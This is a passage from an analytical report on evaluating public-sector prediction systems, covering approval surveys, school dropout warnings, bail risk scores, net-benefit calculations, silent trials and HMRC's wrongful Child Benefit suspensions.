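Approval can also be high because nobody asked the people harmed. A vendor's customers are usually managers, who see staff time saved and cases closed. In the health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a manager could see accurate forecasts of spending, but a sick patient whose score was too low received no offer of extra care and had little reason to suspect that a model was involved.

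Even people who know that an agency has checked or refused them may not know why. When DWP staff check a flagged request for an advance, the department doesn't tell them that the model referred it, so they can't tell the claimant. A count of complaints about the model would miss people who complained only about a delay. A rejected job applicant can't compare their result with those of other applicants.

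The word "trustworthy" can obscure this difference between a system's record and its reputation. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that researchers use the word sometimes for a system's qualities and sometimes for people's perception of those qualities. They conclude that people with the power to define trustworthiness shape what counts as trustworthy. A manager's survey response is direct evidence of how the manager perceives the system, but it is evidence of the system's qualities only to the extent that the manager can see its errors.

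### Is disapproval just an aversion to algorithms?

Some experiments suggest that people judge algorithms more strictly than they judge humans. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for instance about how well business students would perform. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human. An agency that followed this preference would make more errors.

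Other results show that this reaction varies. The same researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, people were about equally willing to accept human and automated assessment for insurance.

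Aversion to algorithms also leaves much of the opposition in the exam case unexplained. Teachers produced the rankings, yet 78% of the students who answered opposed the rule against challenging the rankings. They objected to having no way to correct a human judgement. An agency can test for aversion to algorithms by describing the same procedure to two groups, telling one that a model makes the prediction and the other that an employee does. If both groups object equally to the lack of an appeal, the appeal rules are the problem.

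A well-founded objection to a system doesn't show that the alternative is better, so an agency still has to compare the errors of both. Students were right that the model could misjudge individuals, but teachers' estimates also had errors, as did the decisions of Amsterdam's caseworkers.

### Is approval by the people affected enough?

The best argument for relying on affected people's approval is that they bear the consequences and know things that officials don't. A claimant knows whether a two-week delay means a late bill or an eviction notice. When a decision affects only the person who agrees to it, and that person understands the risks, their consent is a strong reason to go ahead.

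Most of these decisions affect people who disagree with each other. If a system serves 90% of applicants well and repeatedly refuses the other 10% by mistake, a large majority may approve of it, but they can't consent on behalf of the people the system refuses. Participants in the survey by Bosri and colleagues reasoned similarly when they accepted favouritism towards one group because everyone else would get a correct result. Their agreement would do little for a candidate who lost a job to someone in the favoured group.

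Approval also applies only to what people were asked about. The 89% who supported Ofqual's aims had not agreed to every method of pursuing them, and many opposed the limits on appeals. Approval of a general aim, such as fair grades, is weak evidence that people would accept a particular student's lower grade.

Approval is therefore good evidence of how people experience a procedure, including whether they understand the reasons they are given and can use the appeal process. But it is weak evidence of how often the system is wrong or whether it treats groups differently, because individuals can rarely observe either. Disapproval can reveal a problem that nobody has measured, but an agency has to investigate to learn how common the problem is.

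### How can an agency ask in an informative way?

The agency should draw the sample from its records of everyone the system decided about, including people who never complained. In the benefit example, a random sample of 500 applicants would include about 93 the model had wrongly flagged, enough to estimate their approval to within about ten percentage points. If a mistake affects 1% of applicants, the sample would include about five of them, so the agency would need to survey that group separately. It should also publish the results by group, since the overall figure in Ofqual's consultation hid students' opposition.

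People can usefully answer different questions at different stages. Before an agency buys or builds a system, it can ask people whether the purpose is acceptable and which errors would do most damage. Once it has test results, it can ask about the errors the system makes. After launch, it can ask people how the process worked for them, and compare the answers of those who received a favourable decision with the answers of those who did not.

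Questions about specific errors are more informative than questions about principles. Ofqual could have described a school with no A*s in the past three years and asked what should happen if its best student deserved one. It could have asked whether the student should be able to appeal, what evidence should count, and how quickly someone should decide. By May, Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 results, so it could also have shown people anonymised examples of students whose calculated grades differed from their real ones.

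People also need to know what their answers can change. An agency can say in advance whether it will consider a different threshold, a new appeal route or dropping the system, and afterwards publish what it changed and why it rejected other requests. Amsterdam took the advice of its recipients' council on which data to use, but rejected the council's advice to stop the experiment. A survey of how satisfied the council was with its meetings would not have shown this difference.

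## Does better prediction lead to better outcomes?

Whether a system achieves its purpose, such as keeping pupils in school or getting defendants to return to court, depends on what people do with its predictions and whether those actions work. Public approval and good performance in testing do not show that it does.

### From a score to an outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps between a prediction and an outcome. A model turns what an organisation knows about a person (X) into a score (R). A threshold or a member of staff turns the score into a category, such as "at risk of dropping out". Someone then makes a decision (D), such as offering time with a counsellor, and the decision may change the outcome (Y). Telling a counsellor that a pupil has an 80% chance of dropping out can help the pupil only if the counsellor then acts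 differently.

The benefit of a more accurate prediction can be lost at any later step. Suppose 100 of a district's 1,000 pupils will leave school early without help. The model flags 80 of them, counsellors contact half of the pupils it flags, and one in four of the would-be leavers they contact decides to stay as a result.

| | Would-be leavers flagged | Contacted | Kept in school |
|---|---|---|---|
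| Starting point | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Model's recall rises to 90% | 90 | 45 | 11 |
| Counsellors contact three-quarters of flagged pupils | 80 | 60 | 15 |
| Help works for half instead of a quarter | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Help does not work | 80 | 40 | 0 |

Even with perfect recall, counsellors would keep only 12 or 13 pupils in school. If the model reaches 90% recall by flagging many more pupils, and counsellors have no extra time, they may contact fewer of those who would otherwise drop out.

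Staff can also ignore a prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large Swiss pilot that randomly gave some caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Staff are more likely to ignore a tool that often raises false alarms, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model. But another sepsis warning led staff to treat more patients, and deaths fell after a hospital introduced a third, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

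Sometimes a prediction is all a decision-maker needs. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because everyone knows what an umbrella does. The effects of counselling, bail and job training are uncertain and vary from person to person, so a prediction alone is not enough to decide who should get them.

### Choosing people by risk or by benefit

When help affects people differently, those at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most. Suppose an agency can help 100 of 300 families who might lose their homes. As before, Y is 1 if the outcome is bad, Y(0) is the outcome without help and Y(1) is the outcome with it.

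| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Risk without help, E[Y(0)\|X] | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Risk with help, E[Y(1)\|X] | 75% | 20% | 8% |
| Reduction in risk | 5 points | 20 points | 2 points |

An agency that chooses by risk helps type A and prevents five families from losing their homes, while choosing by benefit would lead it to help type B and prevent 20. The agency already knows each type's risk exactly, so a more accurate risk model would not help it. Benefit here is E[Y(0) − Y(1)|X]. Raji and colleagues write it as E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], which suits an outcome where higher is better.

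Choosing by benefit keeps 15 more families in their homes for the same money, which is the moral argument for it. The moral argument for choosing by risk is that the worst-off have the strongest claim to help. The disadvantages that put Type A families at risk may also make them hard to help, and a rule based on benefit would then count those disadvantages against them twice. Risk is also easier to estimate, because it requires outcomes only for people who received no help, whereas estimating benefit requires outcomes for comparable people with and without help.

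Agencies sometimes make this choice without discussing it. Many US homelessness services adopted a vulnerability assessment called the VI-SPDAT after the federal government required them to have a formal way to set priorities. The assessment ranks people by risk, so services that adopted it chose to prioritize people by their risk rather than by how much they would benefit.

The agency could also change the help it offers. If more intensive support used three places per family but cut type A's risk from 80% to 20%, the 100 places would cover 33 type A families and keep about 20 of them from losing their homes. That matches the result for type B, so the agency would no longer have to choose between helping the worst-off and preventing the most harm.

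### Did Wisconsin's warnings keep pupils in school?

Since 2012, Wisconsin has given schools a prediction of whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked these predictions for about 215,000 pupils and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

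To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just either side of a cut-off. Pupils who barely qualify for the high-risk label are much like those who just miss it, so a sudden difference in their graduation rates is probably an effect of the label. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6.

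The study therefore leaves open whether the warnings worked. An increase of five points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. One possible reason for a weak effect is that schools had too little guidance or money to act on the warnings. The estimate is also weak evidence about pupils far from the cut-off, including those at the greatest risk.

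The predictions could also lead schools to help the wrong pupils. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, the model predicted a chance of about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for others. A school that started with the pupils with the lowest predicted chances would reach the white pupils first, although both groups needed help equally.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have targeted help just as well without individual scores. Its school districts are highly segregated, and within a school, pupils' test scores and other individual data add little to a forecast of who will graduate. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools or districts are also easier to act on. The argument depends on help working about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. The researchers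 caution against applying it to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Randomised trials of other prediction systems in education have had mixed results. In a US Department of Education trial with 73 schools, early warnings slightly reduced chronic absence in the first year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. At Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year trial. The trial tested predictions and advising together, so the gain may have come more from the advisers than from the model.

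### When more places help more than a better model

If an agency can help only a few people, it has to decide whether to spend its next pound on a better model or on more places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two using the *prediction-access ratio*:

gain from more places / gain from better prediction

They measure each gain as the rise in the share of the worst-off whom the agency reaches, and prediction quality as R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. Suppose the agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, has places for a fifth, and uses a model with an R² of 0.25. If outcomes and errors follow bell curves, their formula gives these results:

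| | Share of the worst-off fifth reached |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 44% |
| R² rises from 0.25 to 0.45 | 54% |
| Places rise from 20% to 40% of the population | 69% |

The extra places gain about 2.5 times as much as the better model (25 points compared with 10), so they are the better use of money unless they cost more than 2.5 times as much. Better prediction matters most when the existing model is nearly useless or nearly perfect, and most public systems are somewhere in between.

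The researchers then tested the idea on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model had an R² of 0.15. About 15% of periods of unemployment lasted more than a year. An agency that screened the riskiest 10% of cases would find 28% of these long periods, and screening the riskiest 25% would find 56%. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer high-risk cases than the complex model, and the agency could make up the difference by screening somewhat more people.

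These results apply to offers of help, because the calculation treats an unneeded offer as harmless. If an agency checked twice as many benefit claims, it would also find more errors, but it would delay payment to many people who had made none.

Waiting for better predictions can also do more harm than good. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which an agency learns more about people each year, but those at greatest risk drop out first. Suppose a tenant has a 30% chance of eviction each year for four years, and help would prevent it completely. Helping immediately removes a 76% risk of eviction over the four years (1 − 0.7⁴). If the agency waits two years to learn more about who needs help, there is a 51% chance that the tenant has already lost the home. The people who remain are also more alike, so the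 agency can get worse at ranking them even as its prediction for each person improves. In this model, early action is best when risks are very unequal or the budget is large.

### What happened when a judge saw a risk score?

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested whether a risk score improved bail decisions. At a first hearing, the judge decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signed promise to return or must deposit cash. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, in every case, but gave the judge the score and its recommendation only if the case number was even. The table covers 1,891 people from the trial's first year.

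| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required only a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The score evidently influenced some decisions, since agreement rose by nearly six points. But the changes towards leniency and strictness roughly cancelled out. The score may also have made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men, though the evidence for this is tentative.

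Whether the changed decisions were better is harder to establish, because nobody knows how the people who had to deposit cash would have behaved if they had been released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment still makes it possible to compare decisions made with and without the score. Suppose 2,000 people are randomly split into two equal groups, and the judge sees the score for only one group. The judge releases 750 people in each group without requiring cash, and 130 of them miss court in the group without the score, compared with 120 in the group with it. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number in each would miss court if everyone were released. Ten fewer mistaken releases therefore mean that, with the score, the judge demanded cash from ten more people who would have missed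 court and ten fewer who would have returned. The score prevented 20 errors, although the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

In the real trial, the score made no significant difference to the number of errors. Automatically following its recommendations would have produced significantly more errors than the judge made in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The recommendation was to demand cash in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%. Many of the extra demands would have been for people who posed no problem. A large language model that made the decisions alone also did worse than the judge. These comparisons treat a needless demand for cash and a mistaken release as equally bad, so a court that cared much more about preventing crime might rate the stricter recommendations more highly.

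Both analyses use interim data from one county, so their findings may not hold in other courts. But Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Larger changes have followed some reforms. In New Jersey, the number of people in jail before trial fell after the state introduced risk assessment, but the state also cut back on cash bail, so the score's contribution is unclear.

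### Why did people do worse than the chatbot they consulted?

A chatbot can be capable of answering a medical question correctly and still fail to help the person who asks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

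| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right action about as often.

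Some of the loss occurred because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those 16 people added any symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when the models suggested the right condition, people often failed to pick it out, since the models made about two suggestions per conversation and only a third were correct.

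Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients got better results than the real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related.

All three models are now well behind the best available. A newer model might recover some of the missing details by asking more questions, but it would take another trial with real users to find out whether people then act on the right suggestion, because the model's exam scores would not measure that.

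Even people with medical training don't reliably benefit from using a model that performs well alone. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed no better with a language model than with their usual resources, though the model did well by itself. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions and became more accurate with a model's help. But the model was wrong on some questions, which the researchers had included without warning the doctors in the invitation, and doctors relied on it when they should not have. A hospital that measured only the average improvement would miss these new errors.

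### How decisions change the next round of data

When a system changes outcomes, it also changes the records used to train the next model, so decisions based on one model can affect the next model's predictions. Suppose a school labels 100 pupils high risk, 60 of whom would drop out without help. The school helps all 100, and 30 drop out. Perdomo and colleagues call a label that helps prevent the outcome it predicts a "self-negating" prophecy.

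A developer who retrains the model on the new records may conclude that such pupils are fairly safe. If the school then stops helping them, 60 of the next 100 will drop out, and a later model will rate such pupils as high risk again.

Feedback can also keep a mistake going. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claims, and 10% of the claims in each contain errors. By chance, the agency checks 300 claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and finds 30 errors and 10. If it divides next year's 400 checks in proportion to the errors found, it will again check 300 and 100 claims, and again find three times as many errors in the first district. To discover that the districts have the same error rate, the agency would have to compare the share of checked claims that contain errors, which is 10% in both, or check some claims at random.

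A reform can make a model's training data out of date. If a court starts sending people text reminders and more of them return, a model trained on earlier cases will overestimate their risk of missing court. Raji and colleagues use the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that reflect conditions that no longer exist. A judge who trusts them may detain people who would have returned after a reminder.

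### Is predictive accuracy enough to justify a decision?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about the person on that basis. Developers justify such systems mainly by their accuracy, but the paper argues that accuracy isn't enough, because a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. The predicted outcome may not match the real goal, the people the system judges may differ from those in the training data, and some futures are too uncertain to predict well. Errors may fall more heavily on some groups, people have few ways to contest a prediction about themselves, and they may change their behaviour to suit the measure.

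Because these faults recur in many fields, the four researchers want developers to show that a system avoids them before anyone relies on it. They also doubt that prediction helps an institution learn what to do. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) quotes their remark that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not "help us discover better interventions". The Wisconsin case fits this criticism, since the state knew which pupils were likely to leave but not which kind of help would keep them.

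The usual reply is that human decisions may be worse. Recht reviews about a century of comparisons between people and statistical rules. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men seeking parole in Illinois by adding up 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether they had held a job. His scores predicted who would break parole about as well as two prison psychiatrists did, or better. A later review of 136 such comparisons found that statistical methods were clearly better than human experts in 46% of them, about equal in 48%, and clearly worse in fewer than 6%.

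Recht accepts this evidence but argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee the result. Both sides predict one of a few possible outcomes from the same recorded facts, and the winner is whoever is right more often, so a rule fitted to past averages is almost bound to do well. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made these contests famous, gave an example of what a rule can miss. Records may show that a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg will make a better forecast for this Friday.

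Dane County's judge similarly had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, none of which went into the score. That may be why the judge made fewer errors than the recommendation, although the recommendation's stricter standard could also explain the difference.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who assumes that dropping a model makes decisions fairer or more accurate, since the people who take over may also be biased, as Amsterdam's caseworkers were. But nearly all of these comparisons measured whether people or models predicted better, not whether anyone was better off as a result, so the objection that good predictions may lead to no useful action remains unanswered.

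Agencies can also use a simple rule instead of a complex model or an official's judgement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that agencies without a model often use simple priority categories, such as local ties or health needs for housing vouchers. A simple published rule can be a strong alternative to a complex model. Germany's one-page decision tree found nearly as many high-risk jobseekers as the complex model did, and Wisconsin could have directed help by school without scoring individual children.

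## What should an evaluation measure besides accuracy?

An agency choosing between a model, a simple rule and its current staff needs to know how each would affect the people it decides about. It can collect some of this evidence before it builds anything. Other evidence, such as how long wrongly refused people wait for their money, is available only once the system is making real decisions.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, in effect piloted a different decision system from the one it launched. It compared Child Benefit records with Home Office travel data to find parents who had moved abroad. Dunton (2026) reports in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* that a 2024 pilot looked like a success, but the full version dropped an early check of payroll records, which can show that a parent still works in Britain. The first wave, from August 2025, consisted of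 23,794 enquiries, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By 30 November, HMRC had confirmed that 14,994 of these families (63%) were eligible, Laleye (2025) reports in *HMRC warning*. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident, although matching two sets of records doesn't require a trained model.

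The plan below follows the order in which evidence becomes available.

| Stage | Main quantity | How to collect it | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | Errors, delays and costs of the existing process | Experienced staff re-examine a random sample of past decisions | Even a perfect model would not repay its cost, or nobody can say what staff would do differently with a score |
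| On past data | Net benefit | Run the model on past cases that it was not trained on | The existing process or a simple rule does as well |
| Trial without consequences | Net benefit on new cases | Score cases as they arrive, but hide the scores from staff | Results fall well below those on past data, and no fix works on further new cases |
| Limited live trial | Harm to wrongly flagged people, and effect on outcomes | Use the full procedure on a small random group and follow what happens to them | Harm exceeds a limit set in advance, or outcomes are no better than under the existing process |
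| In use | The same quantities, plus changes over time | Keep monthly records and check random cases | Results cross a limit and the agency can't correct them by a fixed date |

In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out a similar sequence, with six stages from development on past records, through a randomised trial, to surveillance after launch.

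### Before building

An evaluation should first check, before any model is built, whether a perfect one would save more than it costs. Suppose the benefit agency receives 10,000 applications a year, 700 of them with errors, and finding an error saves £400 on average. A perfect model would save £280,000 a year. If buying, running and supervising the system would cost £300,000 a year, the agency has no need to evaluate it further. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls the full cost the "total cost of ownership" and points out that the same money could pay for other changes. A clearer application form, for instance, might prevent many of the errors.

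An evaluation should compare the planned system with whatever the agency does now. The usual mistake is to compare it with perfect decisions or with no decisions at all. Suppose the agency's caseworkers currently pick 1,000 applications to check and find errors in 200. A model that found 300 errors with the same number of checks would be an improvement, even if it missed more than half of all the errors.

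Before the system is in use, the agency should also record how many people apply, how long payment takes and how often people appeal, because it can't reliably reconstruct these figures after the system has changed them. At the same stage, it should test whether the target matches what the agency cares about.

### On past data: is a correct flag worth the wrongful ones?

Suppose a vendor offers the agency two models. Model X is the one from the first section, which flags 560 applications correctly and 1,860 wrongly. Model Y flags fewer, 420 correctly and 480 wrongly. Y's accuracy is 92.4% and X's is 80%, but X finds 140 more applications with errors.

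*Net benefit* combines the two kinds of flag in one figure:

net benefit = TP/n − w × FP/n

Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of wrongful flags, n the number of applications, and w the harm of one wrongful flag relative to the benefit of one correct flag. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to the profit of an importer who buys in one currency and sells in another, with w as the exchange rate. Net benefit is measured in correct flags per application, so a net benefit of 0.04 is as good as 400 correct flags and no wrongful ones among 10,000 applications.

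The table shows net benefit per 10,000 applications for four values of w.

| | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.20 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X (560 right, 1,860 wrong) | 541 | 467 | 188 | −1,300 |
| Model Y (420 right, 480 wrong) | 415 | 396 | 324 | −60 |
| Caseworkers' current choice (200 right, 800 wrong) | 192 | 160 | 40 | −600 |
| Check everyone (700 right, 9,300 wrong) | 607 | 235 | −1,160 | −8,600 |
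| Check nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

X finds 140 more errors than Y but leads to 1,380 more needless checks, so the two models are equally good when w is 140/1,380, or about 0.10. X is better when w is below that, and Y is better when it is above. Y's higher accuracy doesn't settle the choice, because choosing by accuracy amounts to setting w at 1. The last column uses that value, and the best policy there is to check nobody.

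To estimate w, the agency has to consider what happens to people after a wrongful flag. Suppose 95% of them wait three days, which does £10 of harm, and 5% wait six weeks and fall behind with the rent, which does £800. The average harm is £49.50, and staff time adds £15. With £400 saved per correct flag, w is 64.50/400, or 0.16, so the agency should choose Y. If it could guarantee everyone an answer within three days, w would fall to 25/400, or 0.06, and X would be better. The speed of the checks can therefore determine which model the agency should buy.

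The weight w also determines the threshold. If scores are calibrated, the agency should flag anyone whose risk is above w/(1 + w), which is 14% when w is 0.16 and 6% when w is 0.06.

Choosing a model by accuracy is the most common mistake in evaluations with past data, and accuracy can even fall when a model's estimates improve. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 performance measures using a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They tested it on 894 women with a threshold of 10%, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as needless major surgery. The model underestimated the risk, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Correcting its estimates put more women with harmless tumours above the threshold, which markedly reduced accuracy but did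 not reduce net benefit.

People can dispute any figure for the harm of late rent, so Vickers and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit over the whole range of weights that reasonable people might choose. If Y is better than X throughout that range, nobody has to agree on an exact value. They also suggest subtracting the burden of running the test. If officials would run a perfect model on at most 500 applications to find one error, they should subtract 1/500 from the net benefit, which is 20 correct flags per 10,000 applications.

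Net benefit leaves out information an agency needs. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) notes that two models can have the same net benefit with different numbers of right and wrong flags. When w is 0.10, X and Y score 374 and 372, but X requires 2,420 checks and Y only 900. Overall net benefit also doesn't show whether the needless checks fall mostly on one group, so the agency should calculate net benefit separately for each group that is large enough.

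Researchers differ on what to do when the estimates are uncertain. Vickers and colleagues argue that decision-makers should generally choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) suggests that high uncertainty can be a reason to collect more data before changing practice. The second view seems better suited to a benefit system, where switching is expensive and early mistakes can leave people without money. The next stage can collect that data cheaply.

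### A trial without consequences

In a *silent trial*, the model scores real cases as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores and decide as usual. This shows whether the model works with current data, without putting anyone at risk.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. On past images, it had an AUC of 0.90. When the researchers ran it silently on 523 kidneys from new patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model had flagged every kidney, which made its recall 100%, so measuring recall alone would have hidden the failure.

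The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Once the team converted the new images, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model and tested it in a second silent trial, which was necessary because they had found the fix by experimenting on the first trial's data.

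| | AUC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past images | 0.90 | 92% | 31% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| First silent trial, after the format fix | 0.85 | 98% | 68% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 46% |

The final AUC is slightly higher than the original, but the false positive rate is 50% higher. A hospital that checked only the AUC would underestimate how many false alarms it would get.

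*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials, which overwhelmingly reported AUC, precision, recall and similar metrics. Far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was actually wrong with the patients, and the trials reported relatively little about how staff would use the system.

Checking only the flagged cases is the easiest way for an agency to misread a silent trial. With model Y, 280 of the 9,100 unflagged applications contain errors, but the agency doesn't know that. Staff could check a random 500 of them without delaying anyone's payment. They would find about 15 errors, which means that the model probably misses between 140 and 420 in total and has a recall between 50% and 75%. That range is wide, but without the sample the agency would have no estimate of recall.

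A silent trial may also be easier to approve than a live one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that hiding a model's output from radiologists allowed hospital governance teams to approve the test as a service evaluation. But a silent trial can't show how staff would react to the scores or how a wrongful flag would affect someone.

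### A limited live trial

A small live trial replaces the guesses about £10 and £800 with evidence. Above all, it should measure how long each wrongful decision lasts and what happens to the person in the meantime. In the example above, the average wait is about five days, but the 5% who wait six weeks suffer four-fifths of the harm. The agency should therefore publish the longest waits as well as the average, and call a random sample of wrongly flagged people to ask whether they missed a bill, borrowed money or lost their home.

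An evaluation should also count the time and money that people spend proving that they are entitled. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes Simon Pilbrow, who took a five-day family holiday to Vienna in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow. HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return, stopped his Child Benefit and asked him to complete a 12-page form. If such a form and its supporting documents took each family two hours, the 14,994 families later found eligible spent about 30,000 hours that don't appear in HMRC's staff costs, about as much as 17 full-time employees work in a year.

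Pilbrow's letter at least gave a reason specific enough to dispute. An agency can test the quality of its reasons by putting a known mistake into some sample cases, such as a rent of £7,000 instead of £700, and sending the resulting letters to volunteers who resemble its applicants. It can then measure the share of volunteers who identify the wrong fact and say which document would correct it.

Staff overrides are harder to interpret. If caseworkers almost never overrule the model, the model may be excellent or they may have stopped checking. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* explains that counting the overrides that turned out to be mistakes doesn't show which is true, because a reasonable decision can still turn out badly. For example, a caseworker may have good grounds to overrule the model in a type of case where it is right 60% of the time, and the model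 may still prove right. A fairer test is for a second caseworker to review a random sample of accepted and overruled flags, using only what the first one knew at the time.

Evaluations should also report override rates by group. The same paper describes a 2011 Kentucky law that told judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, unless they gave a reason not to. These releases rose after the law took effect, but the short-term increase was 30% larger for white than for Black defendants at low risk, and 62% larger at moderate risk. Judges may have used their discretion differently for the two groups. A before-and-after study can't prove this, but an agency that saw such a gap would know which decisions to examine.

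The agency has to set a stopping rule before the trial starts, because people who have invested in a project can usually find a reason to continue. With model Y, 47% of flags should be correct, so the agency could decide to stop if fewer than 35 of the first 100 are. This rule would stop the trial by mistake less than 1% of the time if the model works as expected, and would stop it about 98% of the time if only 25% of flags are truly correct. If HMRC had started with a typical batch of 200 enquiries, it would have found at least 126 of the families eligible and could have held back the remaining 23,594 letters.

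Such a rule works only if the agency waits long enough to know which flags were wrong. People need time to find documents, and someone who hasn't replied may look guilty in the records. Laleye reports that HMRC made four times as many mistakes as officials had previously admitted. By January 2026, according to Dunton, HMRC had reinstated almost three-quarters of the payments. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* gives a lower figure of about 13,700 families whose payments were wrongly suspended.

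The greatest risk in a live trial is that it has better staff or more careful procedures than the system will have at launch. The Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that the audit office found HMRC had removed the payroll checks because it lacked experienced staff. Once an agency removes a safeguard, its trial results no longer apply, and it should run the trial again. HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with changes and an initial period of closer control, which it called "hypercare".

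### In use

A system that passes every trial can still get worse later, and the records agencies normally keep, such as appeal results, may not show it. Suppose an agency refuses 300 people in a year, 60 of them appeal, and 30 win. The agency knows of 30 wrongful refusals, but the true share could be anywhere from 10%, if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct, to 90%, if every one was wrong. People who don't appeal may have accepted a correct decision, but they may also be ill, afraid of the agency or unaware that they can appeal.

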